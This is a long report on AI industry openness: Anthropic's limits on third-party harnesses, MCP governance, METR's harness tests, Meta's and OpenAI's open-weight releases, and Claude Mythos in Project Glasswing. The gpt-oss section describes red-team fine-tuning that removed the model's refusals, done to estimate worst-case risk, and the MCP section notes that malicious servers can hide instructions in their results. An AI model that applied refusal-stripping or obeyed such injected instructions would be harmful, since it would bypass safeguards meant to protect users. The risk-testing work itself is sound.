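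Critics also doubted the capacity argument. One Hacker News user pointed out that every plan already has hard limits, which Anthropic could lower, and that Claude Code's own scheduling feature can use up a plan just as easily. On this view, Anthropic was subsidising its own tools to keep people on its platform. One reply is that lower limits would also hurt people who work in short bursts, and that Claude Code wastes less computing power than most outside harnesses.

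But Anthropic had a fairer option. Another commenter suggested counting round-the-clock use more heavily against the limits, whichever harness it came from. That would have dealt with the strain without favouring Anthropic's products. The May plan came closer to this because it would have charged for automated use of Claude Code as well, but it angered more people.

Steinberger accused Anthropic of copying OpenClaw's popular features into its closed product and then shutting the open tool out. According to TechDefused's *Anthropic cuts off Claude Code subscribers from third-party AI agents*, he said the timing was no coincidence. The dates partly support this. Anthropic stopped covering OpenClaw about five weeks after adding scheduled jobs and control from a phone to its own products. However, it had been blocking outside harnesses since January, before it had either feature, and the best-known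 one it blocked then was a coding tool. OpenClaw's licence also allows anyone to copy it.

Steinberger was working for OpenAI by April, so neither side was neutral, and Anthropic had little reason to subsidise the project. Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed* reports that Steinberger urged Anthropic to reconsider and shared workarounds after the change. Whatever Anthropic intended, the change favoured its own products, because subscribers who wanted scheduled jobs at a flat price could now get them from Anthropic but not from OpenClaw.

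Anthropic's later retreat suggests it had more choice than the April email implied. Megalaa and colleagues say OpenAI's generous usage limits forced Anthropic to abandon planned cuts several times. The shortage of computing power may also have eased, since Anthropic was adding capacity, including access to a data centre with more than 220,000 chips.

### How OpenAI courted developers

OpenAI took advantage of each round of complaints. Right after the January blocks, OpenCode's creator, Dax Raad, announced that OpenCode would work with OpenAI to let Codex subscribers use their plans inside it. Hacker News users say that OpenAI employees have publicly approved the same arrangement for other outside agents, but a developer who wanted to build a paid app on it could not find a formal rule.

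Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* reports that in May, while Anthropic's staff were answering angry posts about the new credit, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, offered new business customers two months of free Codex. Some developers were receptive, including Kun Chen, a former engineer at Meta and Microsoft, who was "increasingly bullish about OpenAI" and argued that its newest model had already overtaken Claude at coding.

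OpenAI soon faced the same economics. In June, SemiAnalysis had found OpenAI's $200 plan much more generous than Anthropic's, but by early October OpenAI had halved the plan's usage and removed the comparisons between plans from its pricing page. By that month, Megalaa and colleagues put the value of Anthropic's subscriptions at more than five times that of OpenAI's, which gave a developer who had switched to OpenAI in May for cheaper tokens a reason to switch back.

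### Open code and a rented model

OpenClaw's users could always use the same Claude models through the API by paying per token, and the April change did not affect those who already did. But Anthropic alone set the prices and decided how much notice to give, which was less than a day in April and about a month in May.

Developers who pay full price can also lose access. In June 2025 the company behind the coding tool Windsurf said that Anthropic had cut nearly all of its direct capacity for Claude 3 models with less than a week's notice. The company had to stop offering direct access to free users, and took weeks to restore it for paying users.

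Subscribers have since taken Anthropic to court over its limits. *Anthropic must face Claude Max ad claims, report says* (Constantin, 2026) describes a November ruling by a federal judge in California. Anthropic had advertised its $100 and $200 plans as giving five and 20 times the usage of the $20 plan. The plaintiffs calculated that, for one Claude model, the real figures over a week were 3.5 and six times. The judge let them proceed with claims of negligent misrepresentation and breach of contract, but rejected a claim that Anthropic had acted unfairly by tightening limits during a billing period. If that rejection stands, customers will have a harder time objecting when limits shrink partway through a month.

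OpenClaw's open licence did not help with Anthropic's limits, because it covers the harness and not Claude. The maintainers could make OpenClaw use fewer tokens, but they could not restore the old price. Steinberger also switched off OpenClaw's timer for use through Claude Code. OpenClaw's documentation now warns that Anthropic can change its billing "without an OpenClaw release".

The open code makes it easier to leave a model provider, since users can keep their harness and memory files when they change models. OpenClaw's documentation suggests subscriptions from OpenAI and three Chinese developers. These alternatives are less useful to someone who depends on Claude, and one Hacker News commenter called OpenClaw almost useless without it. Another, replying to Steinberger, was relieved that capable open-weight models exist, because they limit how badly a closed provider can treat its customers.

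## Codex, Claude Code and MCP: which parts of an agent the labs open

OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their strongest models private, but both publish some of the software around them. OpenAI publishes the harness of Codex, its coding agent. Anthropic keeps the harness of Claude Code closed, but it created and later donated the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting models to tools.

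### Who may change the harness

Codex and Claude Code do much the same job. A programmer types a request, and the agent reads the project's files, edits them and runs the tests. OpenAI and Anthropic set very different rules for outsiders, and neither company's rules match those of a community project such as OpenClaw.

| | Codex command-line tool | Claude Code | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence | Apache 2.0 | All rights reserved | MIT |
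| May outsiders change the code and sell the result? | Yes | No | Yes |
| What outsiders can contribute | Bug reports, analysis, feature requests | Bug reports and feedback | Code, which the maintainers review |
| Who decides on changes | OpenAI | Anthropic | Steinberger and the other maintainers |

OpenAI lists Codex's command-line tool and developer toolkit as open source, but not its web version or its extension for code editors. Two OpenAI employees, Bonamy and Choi (2026), point out in *Codex as a platform* that "model access and managed services remain separate". A company can therefore build Codex into its own product and rewrite any part of the harness but, as with OpenClaw, has to arrange access to a model separately.

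OpenAI also refuses code from outsiders. According to OpenAI's *Contributing*, outside changes often fix low-priority problems, and reviewing them can take longer than writing the fix, particularly now that Codex can write it. OpenClaw's maintainers also receive a very large number of contributions, but they still accept them. A company that dislikes a decision about Codex can maintain its own copy, but it can't submit a correction to the version everyone else uses.

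Anthropic has a public GitHub page for Claude Code, where it shares plugins and accepts bug reports. It lets other companies include Claude Code in their products if they leave the program unmodified and each user signs in and pays through their own account. *Is Claude Code Open Source?*, a guide on the site fast.io, reports that Anthropic accidentally included 512,000 lines of the program's code in a release on 31 March 2026. The leak let people read the code but gave them no right to use it.

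A security team that wants Codex to ask for approval before touching certain files can change the relevant code. With Claude Code, the team has to rely on the settings and plugins that Anthropic supports.

### One request through MCP

Without a shared standard, every harness needs its own connector for every service, so ten harnesses and a thousand services would need 10,000 connectors. With MCP, each harness needs one client (the part that sends requests) and each service needs one server (the part that answers them), for a total of 1,010 pieces of software.

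Suppose the shop from earlier wants its email agent to move a customer's delivery to Friday, and the delivery calendar has an MCP server. In the version that the Model Context Protocol (2026) project published on 28 July, the exchange could run like this:

1. The harness sends the calendar's server a `tools/list` request. The server returns the names of its tools, what each one does and what information each one needs.
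2. The harness sends this list to the model together with the customer's email.
3. The model returns text that selects the tool `move_delivery`, with the order number and the new day.
4. The harness puts the model's choice into a message to the server.
5. Friday delivery costs extra, so the server returns the result `input_required` and a question about the charge. The harness shows the question to the shop's owner, then repeats the call with the owner's answer attached.
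6. The server moves the delivery and returns a confirmation. The harness adds it to the text, and the model writes a reply to the customer.

The core of the message in step 4 is short:

```
{"method": "tools/call",
 "params": {"name": "move_delivery",
            "arguments": {"order": 4127, "day": "Friday"}}}
```

The full message also carries the protocol version and the name of the harness. Since July, every request has contained all the information the server needs, so any of a large company's computers can answer it. Earlier versions kept a session open between the harness and one server, which was harder to run at scale.

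Because the model only reads and writes text, the same MCP server works with Claude, GPT or an open-weight model. But MCP does not stop a malicious server from hiding instructions in its results.

### Why Anthropic gave MCP away

Anthropic published MCP in November 2024. According to Mike Krieger, then Anthropic's chief product officer, MCP started as an internal project to solve a problem the company's teams had. OpenAI, Google and Microsoft adopted it within a year. On 9 December 2025 Anthropic donated it to the new Agentic AI Foundation, a fund within the Linux Foundation. The Linux Foundation is a non-profit that looks after the core of the Linux operating system and many other open-source projects.

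Block and OpenAI also made founding donations. Block, which owns the payment service Square, contributed goose, an open-source agent that runs on the user's machine and uses MCP for its tools. OpenAI contributed AGENTS.md, a convention for a text file that tells coding agents how to work on a project. According to the Agentic AI Foundation (2025), more than 60,000 open-source projects and agent tools had adopted AGENTS.md.

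Anthropic's *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation* (2025) gives neutrality as the main reason for the donation. Neutrality matters to competitors such as OpenAI, which would take a risk by building ChatGPT's connections on a standard that Anthropic could change or withdraw at will. Dane Knecht, chief technology officer of the internet company Cloudflare, made a similar point about developers, who can build on an open standard without fear of being locked in to one supplier.

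Anthropic also benefits commercially. When the design company Figma writes an MCP server, Claude can work with Figma's designs without Anthropic having to write the connector. Claude's directory listed just over 75 connectors at the time of the donation and more than 950 by July 2026, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). Monthly downloads of MCP's developer toolkits rose from 97 million to more than 400 million over the same period, though automated systems download such packages repeatedly, so the figures don't show how many people use them. Competing models can use many of the same servers, so Anthropic gives up an exclusive advantage in connectors in exchange for a larger market in which it can sell Claude.

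Google did something similar with Android and Chrome. In Interconnects' *What comes next with open models*, Nathan Lambert quotes the investor Bill Gurley's 2011 argument that Google meant these products to keep other companies from getting between it and its users, not to make a profit. Search paid for them, and Google's memo in favour of openness exempted search and advertising. Lambert thinks that most AI companies still regard the model as the product and that publishing the weights of a model sold through an API would be "business suicide".

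OpenAI applies the same reasoning to its harness. In September 2026 it began running the Codex harness for other companies' agents. According to OpenAI's *Introducing the Agents API* (2026), it charges no extra fee for this, so customers pay only for the tokens and tools their agents use. OpenAI can sell tokens to accountants this way without designing tax software. Bonamy and Choi report that two firms, Thrive Holdings and Crete, used Codex to process 7,000 tax returns in a pilot and cut preparation time by about a third.

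Anthropic has less reason to open Claude Code, because publishing the source code would make it easier for third-party harnesses to impersonate Claude Code and use its subscriptions.

### Who governs MCP now

The donation separated control of money from control of the standard. The foundation's governing board decides on budgets, members and new projects. According to The Stack, the eight top-level members, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, each paid $350,000 for influence over these decisions. The foundation had 146 members by February 2026, when it appointed David Nalley of Amazon's cloud business to chair the board (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026). Mazin Gilbert is the foundation's executive director.

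MCP's maintainers, not the board, control its technical direction. When Anthropic donated MCP, the Model Context Protocol (2025) project announced that its existing maintainers would stay in charge. Under the project's rules, two lead maintainers can veto any technical decision, and they appoint and remove the core maintainers. The two are David Soria Parra, who co-invented MCP at Anthropic, and Den Delimarsky, also of Anthropic, whom the project promoted in April 2026. The core maintainers include Clare Liguori of Amazon and Nick Cooper of OpenAI.

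Companies have no reserved seats, and maintainers keep their roles if they change employers. So Anthropic as a company has no vote on the specification, but two of its employees make the final decisions, much as an OpenAI employee does at OpenClaw. Only the lead maintainers can propose changes to the governance rules, and these changes need approval from two-thirds of the core maintainers and from LF Projects, a Linux Foundation company.

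This gives Anthropic's staff more power than the word "neutral" suggests, but they would struggle to use it against competitors. The specification's Apache licence lets OpenAI, Google and Microsoft continue with an older version or write their own. If they did, MCP would lose much of its value to Anthropic, because fewer companies would write servers for it.

### How much the harness adds

The most careful test of harnesses found almost no difference between them, which suggests that a lab gives away little by publishing one. METR (2026), a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, compared harnesses by the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes in half of its attempts.

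METR ran Anthropic's Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in ReAct, a simple loop in which the model acts, reads the result and acts again. It also ran OpenAI's GPT-5 in Codex and in Triframe, in which copies of the model propose several actions and other copies rate them. METR then recalculated the results on many random samples of the data. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, but neither difference was statistically significant.

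Each pair had the same token budget. METR later gave Claude Code four times as many tokens, and its time horizon barely changed. But METR's tasks have no human user, whereas people normally use Claude Code and Codex interactively. GPT-5 in Codex often ended its work by offering to do more, although there was no user to reply.

The forum post *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that much of the practical progress in coding during 2025 came from Claude Code and Codex, not from better models, and that METR missed it by using its own harness. However, METR had tested both tools. Its results don't rule out large gains for a programmer who checks and redirects the agent, but they are hard to reconcile with harnesses explaining most of the progress on unattended work. The time horizons METR measured rose from minutes for GPT-4 in 2023 to hours for Opus 4.5, even though it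 used fairly simple harnesses throughout.

Other tests found larger effects. *The State Of AI Harness Engineering 2026* (Zaninotto, 2026) cites one in which the same model solved between 17 and 22 of 25 tasks (68% to 88%), depending on which of eight harnesses it used. Luck could account for much of that five-task difference.

Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 tasks that agents carry out by typing commands, has a similar problem. *Harness Performance on Terminal-Bench* (Vaughan, 2026) gives scores of 81.8% for the harness ForgeCode and 77.3% for Codex in April. The gap is about four tasks, and the leaderboard ranks combinations of harness and model, so the scores do not isolate the harness's effect.

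OpenAI reports a much bigger effect on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar games whose rules the model must work out. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with a sixth of the output tokens, when the harness kept the model's earlier reasoning and condensed long histories. *OpenAI opens Codex Harness under Apache-2.0 on August 20* (Reed, 2026) reports that the benchmark's organisers officially scored the same model at 7.8%. Their co-founder François Chollet considers such features reasonable if every API customer can use them and nobody has tuned them to the benchmark.

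Keeping the model's reasoning between moves helps enormously, because a harness that discards it makes the model start again each time. The choice between two competent harnesses matters less. Synopticon Research's *Harness Effect* (2026) found that specialised harnesses beat generic ones in 34 of 36 comparisons, often by 20 to 50 percentage points. But many of the specialised harnesses were built for the benchmark they were tested on, and some of the "generic" ones were little more than a direct question to the model.

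*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* compared working coding harnesses, including goose and OpenCode, on two models. For the same model, success rates differed by at most eight percentage points. Tokens used per solved task differed by up to a factor of 40. For someone paying by the token, a task that costs $1 with one harness could cost $40 with another, so the choice of harness may affect the cost more than the success rate.

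### Whether open weights produce more harnesses

Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) argues that closed developers will build a limited number of harnesses. Claude Code is excellent for programming, but Anthropic won't make an equivalent for every trade. With open weights, anyone can build a harness for a particular job and sell it, so AI becomes useful to more people.

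Closed models already have many harnesses, though. OpenClaw and OpenCode both run on them, and OpenAI invites companies to build specialised products on Codex. API access is enough to build a harness for most jobs.

Open weights matter more when the job requires control over the model itself. A search-and-rescue drone can't wait for responses from a distant data centre, so its model has to run on board. A company that has spent a year adapting its harness to one model may want a copy that nobody can withdraw and that it can fine-tune on records of the harness in use.

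The labs reply that a model works best in the harness it was trained with. Willison (2026), in *How I think about Codex*, quotes Gabriel Chua of OpenAI as saying that Codex models learn to use tools, condense their history and check their work inside the Codex harness. OpenAI then adapts the harness to how the model plans and recovers from mistakes. Lambert adds that closed labs can fit everything together, from the chips to the user interface, whereas an open model has to work on many companies' machines and with many tools.

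That is plausible, but METR's results suggest that the benefit is modest. Anthropic had optimised Claude Code for its own models, yet it did no better than a basic loop. The Codex result is weaker evidence about the fit between model and harness, because METR used the general GPT-5 rather than GPT-5-Codex, the version trained for that harness. METR thinks GPT-5-Codex might do much better in Codex, but doubts that it would more than double the time horizon.

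Developers that publish both a model's weights and a harness can also train the two together, and others can then fine-tune the model for their own harnesses. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights and has released a harness under the MIT licence. According to the newsletter writer rickhigh, users can replace every part of the harness, including the model and the agent loop.

Lambert sees more promise in small open models for narrow, repetitive jobs, where they could be ten times faster and a hundred times cheaper than the best closed models. A closed agent could use them as tools. For example, a shop might use a small model on its own computer to sort its mail, and pay for Claude only when a complaint needs a careful answer.

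## Meta and OpenAI: companies that changed their minds about open weights

A developer gives up little by releasing a harness but far more by releasing a model's weights, because any hosting company can then compete with it by selling access to the model. Meta and OpenAI have each published weights, stopped, and started again.

| Date | Model | What the company did with the weights |
|---|---|---|
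| 2019 | OpenAI's GPT-2 | Published them in stages |
| 2020 | OpenAI's GPT-3 | Kept them |
| From 2023 | Meta's Llama | Published them under Meta's own licences |
| 2025 | Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth | Announced the model but kept the weights |
| August 2025 | OpenAI's gpt-oss | Published them under the Apache 2.0 licence |
| April 2026 | Meta's Muse Spark | Kept them |
| 10 August 2026 | Meta's Muse Glimmer | Published them under the Apache 2.0 licence |
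| 12 October 2026 | Meta's Muse Wonder | Kept them |
| 15 October 2026 | Meta's Muse Spark Open | Published them with limits on commercial use |

### Meta's return to open weights

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, became known in AI for its Llama models, but it took longer and longer to release their weights. According to RedMonk, Meta released some early Llama weights on the day it announced them, but took 96 days with Llama 3.1. It never released Behemoth, the largest Llama 4 model. Meta then rebuilt its AI work from scratch. In April 2026 it released Muse Spark, the first of its new Muse models, as a closed model that it described as "not suitable for open sourcing".

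Four months later Meta changed course. In *The Future is for Everyone*, Zuckerberg argued that it is a mistake to think AI is so dangerous that only "an extreme concentration of power" can make it safe. He wants to spread the technology as widely as possible. But many of his examples are services that Meta would run, such as a free personal agent. These would give people access to a model but no control over its weights.

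Meta did publish the weights of one model, Muse Glimmer, the same day. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) describes it as a 30-billion-parameter model distilled from Muse for agents that run on the user's own machine. In *Introducing Muse Glimmer*, Willison (2026) welcomed the model's Apache 2.0 licence, which allows any commercial use, and called the earlier Llama licences "janky". Meta also promised to publish a version of the much larger Muse Spark 1.2 in the coming weeks, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026).

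Meta kept that promise on 15 October, 66 days later. Its *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes a model with 816 billion parameters, of which 42 billion are used for each token. The model can run on two Apple desktop computers with a combined terabyte of memory, which is enough if each parameter takes about one byte. Kimi K3 has more than three times as many parameters and would not fit.

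By then Meta was selling a better model, Muse Wonder, which it had launched three days earlier. *Muse Wonder* (2026) describes it as part of Meta's most capable series. Developers can use it only through Meta's API and its coding product, Muse Code. The licence for Muse Spark Open is also stricter than Glimmer's. Meta says its "limited commercial terms" allow "many developers" to use the model for free, so some developers presumably have to pay or ask permission.

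Meta gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training because anyone can download it, and says the model met the company's thresholds for release. It published detailed results with the weights but delayed the full evaluation report, even though it could not recall the model if outsiders later found a problem in that report. In an August essay, Zuckerberg had promised that Meta's independent board would approve the safety criteria for releases and review whether each release met them. He had some reason to promise this, because a Meta model had hacked another company days before the essay came out, according to *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026).

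### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

OpenAI gave a more elaborate justification when it returned to open weights in August 2025. The larger of its two gpt-oss models has 117 billion parameters and fits on a single data-centre chip. OpenAI had trained the model to refuse dangerous requests but expected determined attackers to remove the refusals, so it tried what such an attacker would do before deciding whether to publish.

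OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) sets out two questions. Could an attacker fine-tune the model until it reached "High" capability in biology or hacking? And would the release significantly advance what open models could already do in biology? Under OpenAI's safety policy, a model has High capability in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

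Other developers had usually tested whether the model they were about to release would refuse harmful requests. That is a poor guide to what people can do with a copy they are free to change, as Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, point out. The OpenAI team imagined a skilled attacker who could spend millions of dollars on computing but could not train such a model from scratch. They then fine-tuned gpt-oss by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earns a reward:

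1. They rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and its general abilities survived.
2. They made a biology version by training it to answer biology questions with a web browser. Some of its exercises were laboratory procedures into which OpenAI's closed model o3 had inserted errors for it to find.
3. They made a hacking version by training it on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, in which the player breaks into a prepared system to find a hidden piece of text.

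They compared the results with those of o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below High. In biology, they also compared them with the results of three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking.

| Test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Against the open models | Against human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obscure practical knowledge about biological threats | One point higher | About level with Kimi K2 | Below the experts' consensus answers (80%) |
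| Long answers on creating a biological threat | Lower | Level, within the margin of error | Above the experts (about 20%) |
| Finding errors in published lab procedures | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1 | Below the median expert (42%) |
| Finding errors in unpublished lab procedures | Lower | Clearly higher | Below a strong expert (36.4%) |
| Professional hacking challenges | Three points lower | No comparison | No comparison |
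| Attacks on a simulated network, without hints | Both scored 0% | No comparison | No comparison |

SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four more tests. On average, the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1 with a browser. The extra training barely helped with hacking. Wallace and colleagues estimate that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. That many attempts might be practical when searching public code for flaws, but would probably reveal an attacker on a live system.

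OpenAI answered no to both questions, though the second answer depended partly on timing. When the tests began, DeepSeek R1 was the main open model for comparison. Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out while OpenAI was still testing, and they were good enough at biology that gpt-oss no longer stood out.

The comparison with open models is also more likely to overstate the added risk from gpt-oss than to understate it, because OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss and gave it a browser but did neither for the rival models in its own tests. The estimate of what an attacker could achieve is less reliable. OpenAI had filtered some hazardous biology out of the training data and did not test what would happen if an attacker trained the model on that material. The hacking exercises contained no newly discovered flaws in real software, and most of the biology tests used harmless stand-ins for the dangerous steps.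 METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang reviewed the method and made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 the reviewers had marked most urgent.

Wallace and colleagues also warn that comparing each release only with existing open models could allow a series of small steps to reach a dangerous level of capability. OpenAI's closed models have since reached a dangerous level in hacking. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra had met its "Critical" threshold, the level above High. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The case for publishing gpt-oss was that it stayed below High even after hostile fine-tuning, which is not true of Astra. OpenAI requires stronger safeguards for Astra, which it could not keep in place on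 a downloaded copy.

### What companies gain from opening or closing a model

The developers behind the open half of the models that RedMonk tracks have quite different reasons for giving them away.

Nvidia has the simplest business reason to release open weights. It sells the chips that models run on, so everyone who downloads its Nemotron models is a potential customer, and the profit on chips can pay for the training. According to Interconnects, Nvidia also learns what to build next from the people who use its models.

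Google and Alibaba use their models partly to bring customers to their cloud businesses. The same motive may explain why Amazon published the weights of its Ergo model, even though its cloud chief, Matt Garman, had earlier objected. Customers who download Ergo need computers to run it, and they can rent those from Amazon, but they can just as easily rent them from Microsoft. A cloud company can also make money from an open model that another company trained. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all offered Muse Spark Open on the day Meta released it.

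Meta earns its money mainly from advertising. Cheap models lower the cost of the AI features in its apps and make it harder for OpenAI and Anthropic to charge high prices. Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects, thinks this argument is hard to sustain now that it costs billions to keep up. Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model* focuses more on demand, arguing that Meta noticed that the cost of running AI had surged and that businesses wanted control over their models.

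Tunguz sees Meta's API, which offers cheap tokens in exchange for data, as a business model for American open weights. He puts the subsidy at $1.24 per million tokens, or about $12 a month for someone who uses 10 million. However, Meta gets no data from people who run the weights elsewhere, so the exchange would pay for cheap API access rather than open weights.

For a young company, a good open model can win users without a sales force. Mistral, a French developer, became known by publishing weights in 2023. The American startup Thinking Machines has published Inkling. RedMonk counts Inkling and Nemotron as rare exceptions to China's lead in large open models. Thinking Machines also sells a service for fine-tuning open models, so Inkling gives its customers a model to fine-tune.

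Open releases may help with recruiting too, because researchers can show others what they built. Meta's experience suggests that money also attracts researchers. According to AsiaOne's *Meta releases Muse Wonder AI models to challenge Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026), Zuckerberg pledged billions of dollars and aggressively poached researchers before Meta launched Muse Wonder, which is closed.

Some of the motives concern national competition. China supports developers such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, partly through an $8 billion investment fund. Reuters' *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026) reports that Zuckerberg wants the United States to lower barriers to open models so that they can compete with Chinese ones. *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI* (Chan, 2026) reports that he also defends distillation, on the principle that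 "you can learn from anything you can observe". That principle would suit Meta, which has struggled to keep up with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and could train its own models on their models' answers.

OpenAI and Anthropic keep weights closed mainly because they pay for training by selling access to their models. OpenAI could afford to give gpt-oss away. Training the larger gpt-oss model took 2.1 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100s, which would cost about $4 million at an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour. That leaves out salaries, data and failed experiments, but it is a tiny fraction of the cost of a leading model. OpenAI probably lost some sales, because gpt-oss performed nearly as well as o4-mini, one of its cheaper closed models.

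Publishing weights also reveals some of a company's research. Anyone who downloads the larger gpt-oss model can see that it has 36 layers and uses four of 128 specialised sub-networks in each layer for every token. OpenAI did not release the training data. RedMonk attributes part of American companies' reluctance to publish weights to fear of distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on another model's outputs. A developer can ban an account that sends millions of suspicious questions to a closed model, but it can't limit how many questions a rival puts to a downloaded copy.

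Anthropic gives misuse as its primary concern about open weights. For both Anthropic and OpenAI, preventing misuse and protecting revenue are reasons to keep their best models closed, so it is hard to tell from their decisions how much each reason counts. The release of gpt-oss shows that OpenAI will publish a model that passes its tests, but OpenAI also didn't need to keep that model to itself.

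### Lambert's forecast and the releases since March 2026

In March 2026 Lambert predicted that models would divide into three classes. Closed frontier models would do the most demanding office work and coding. Large open models would compete with them and be good enough for many jobs but not others. Small open models would do narrow, repetitive jobs. He expected companies other than Nvidia to become less open over the coming years, and thought the gap between open and closed models was more likely to grow than shrink.

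The prediction about openness has held up poorly so far, at least judging by releases. Meta launched a closed model the next month, as Lambert would have expected, but then published two open ones. Amazon's Ergo and Thinking Machines' Inkling are hard to reconcile with the idea that only Nvidia has a good reason to publish open models.

Meta released its 30-billion-parameter model under Apache 2.0 but limited commercial use of its 816-billion-parameter one. Alibaba did much the same with Qwen 3.8-Max, releasing a 27-billion-parameter version under Apache 2.0 and a 2.4-trillion-parameter version under a restrictive licence. Moonshot tightened its terms between Kimi K2 and Kimi K3. These companies give the most permissive licences to the models that would earn them least, which fits Lambert's view that few of them have a commercial reason to give away a large model.

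The gap between open and closed models has not clearly grown. By summer 2026, Kimi K3 matched Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on a general index and trailed only newer closed models. But it ranked tenth on the Vals Index, which RedMonk considers a more practical test of agents. This lends some support to Lambert, who expected open models to fall behind in specialised work such as law and healthcare, where the necessary training data is not on the public web.

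Open models have specialised more slowly than Lambert hoped. IBM's Granite models are small, with 30 billion parameters or fewer, and aimed at particular business uses. Muse Glimmer is small too, but Meta built it for coding, document analysis and personal assistants, a much wider range than the one to three tasks Lambert had in mind. The largest open models are still built for general use. Kimi K3 competes directly with the best closed models, and Meta promotes Muse Spark Open for long projects and complex software. Lambert thinks open developers will mostly lose this contest, but their efforts benefit customers who want control over a capable general model.

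### What a community can rely on

Someone who built a product on gpt-oss can keep running it whatever OpenAI does next, but the model's knowledge will become outdated. Its training data stops in June 2024, so by December 2026 it has to look up two and a half years of changes in software, laws and prices. The community can fine-tune it, but would need a great deal of money and data to train a successor.

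After Meta turned to closed models, and until Muse Glimmer appeared, developers who had built on Llama could either keep using an ageing Llama model or move to another company's. The software is fairly easy to move, because free programs such as vLLM and llama.cpp run open models from many developers. Fine-tuning is harder to move, because developers have to repeat it on the new weights. They can reuse their training examples and tests, so these are worth more in the long run than any one fine-tuned model.

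Relying on one company to stay open is therefore risky, and it is more reasonable to rely on having some good open model to switch to. Nvidia, Alibaba, Meta and Thinking Machines have different reasons to publish and are unlikely to all stop at the same time. However, Lambert expects rising costs to leave only a few developers of large open models, and those few could tighten their licences without losing many users.

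Even a company that intends to publish can leave developers unable to plan. Meta gave no firm date when it made its promise in August. A startup that wanted to sell a product built on Muse Spark had to wait more than nine weeks for the weights and for the licence that would determine whether it could use them for free.

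## Claude Mythos and Claude Fable: restricted release and sudden withdrawal

A developer that keeps a model's weights can choose who uses the model and can withdraw it later. Anthropic did both in 2026. In April it gave about 50 organisations access to a model that was unusually good at hacking, so that they could repair their software before attackers had a similar model. In June the US government ordered it to cut off foreign users of its two newest models, and Anthropic switched both models off for everyone for 19 days.

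### Who got Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. It did not plan to offer the model to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a programme that instead gave access to eleven launch partners, including Amazon's cloud business, Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access.

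Participants were to use the model for defence, mainly by searching their own systems and open-source code for weaknesses, and to share what they learned where they could. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations. Once the free use ran out, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, five times the price of Opus 4.6.

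Anthropic argued that other developers would soon have models this capable and some might be less careful, so defenders had a short time to find old flaws first. Mythos Preview had already found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker remotely crash any machine running it. It also found a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times.

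In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more members. Anthropic still decided who could join, so members such as CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks had a tool that competitors outside the programme could not buy. The Machine Herald (2026), a news site written by an AI model, mentions reports that an unauthorised group gained access to Mythos.

### What the head start achieved

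According to Anthropic, the programme had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws by 22 May. Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 in Firefox 148.

Open-source projects, many of them run by volunteers, have had a harder time than those companies, which have paid staff to repair their own code. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 such projects itself, and by late May their maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws it had reported. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not write fixes fast enough. Anthropic keeps a public count that covers flaws of every severity and includes the work of other Claude models (Anthropic, 2026).

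| Open-source findings, 2 November 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that the models found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, some without review | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Known to be patched | 629 |

Maintainers have patched about one in eight of the flaws reported to them, and no one has yet checked most of the possible flaws.

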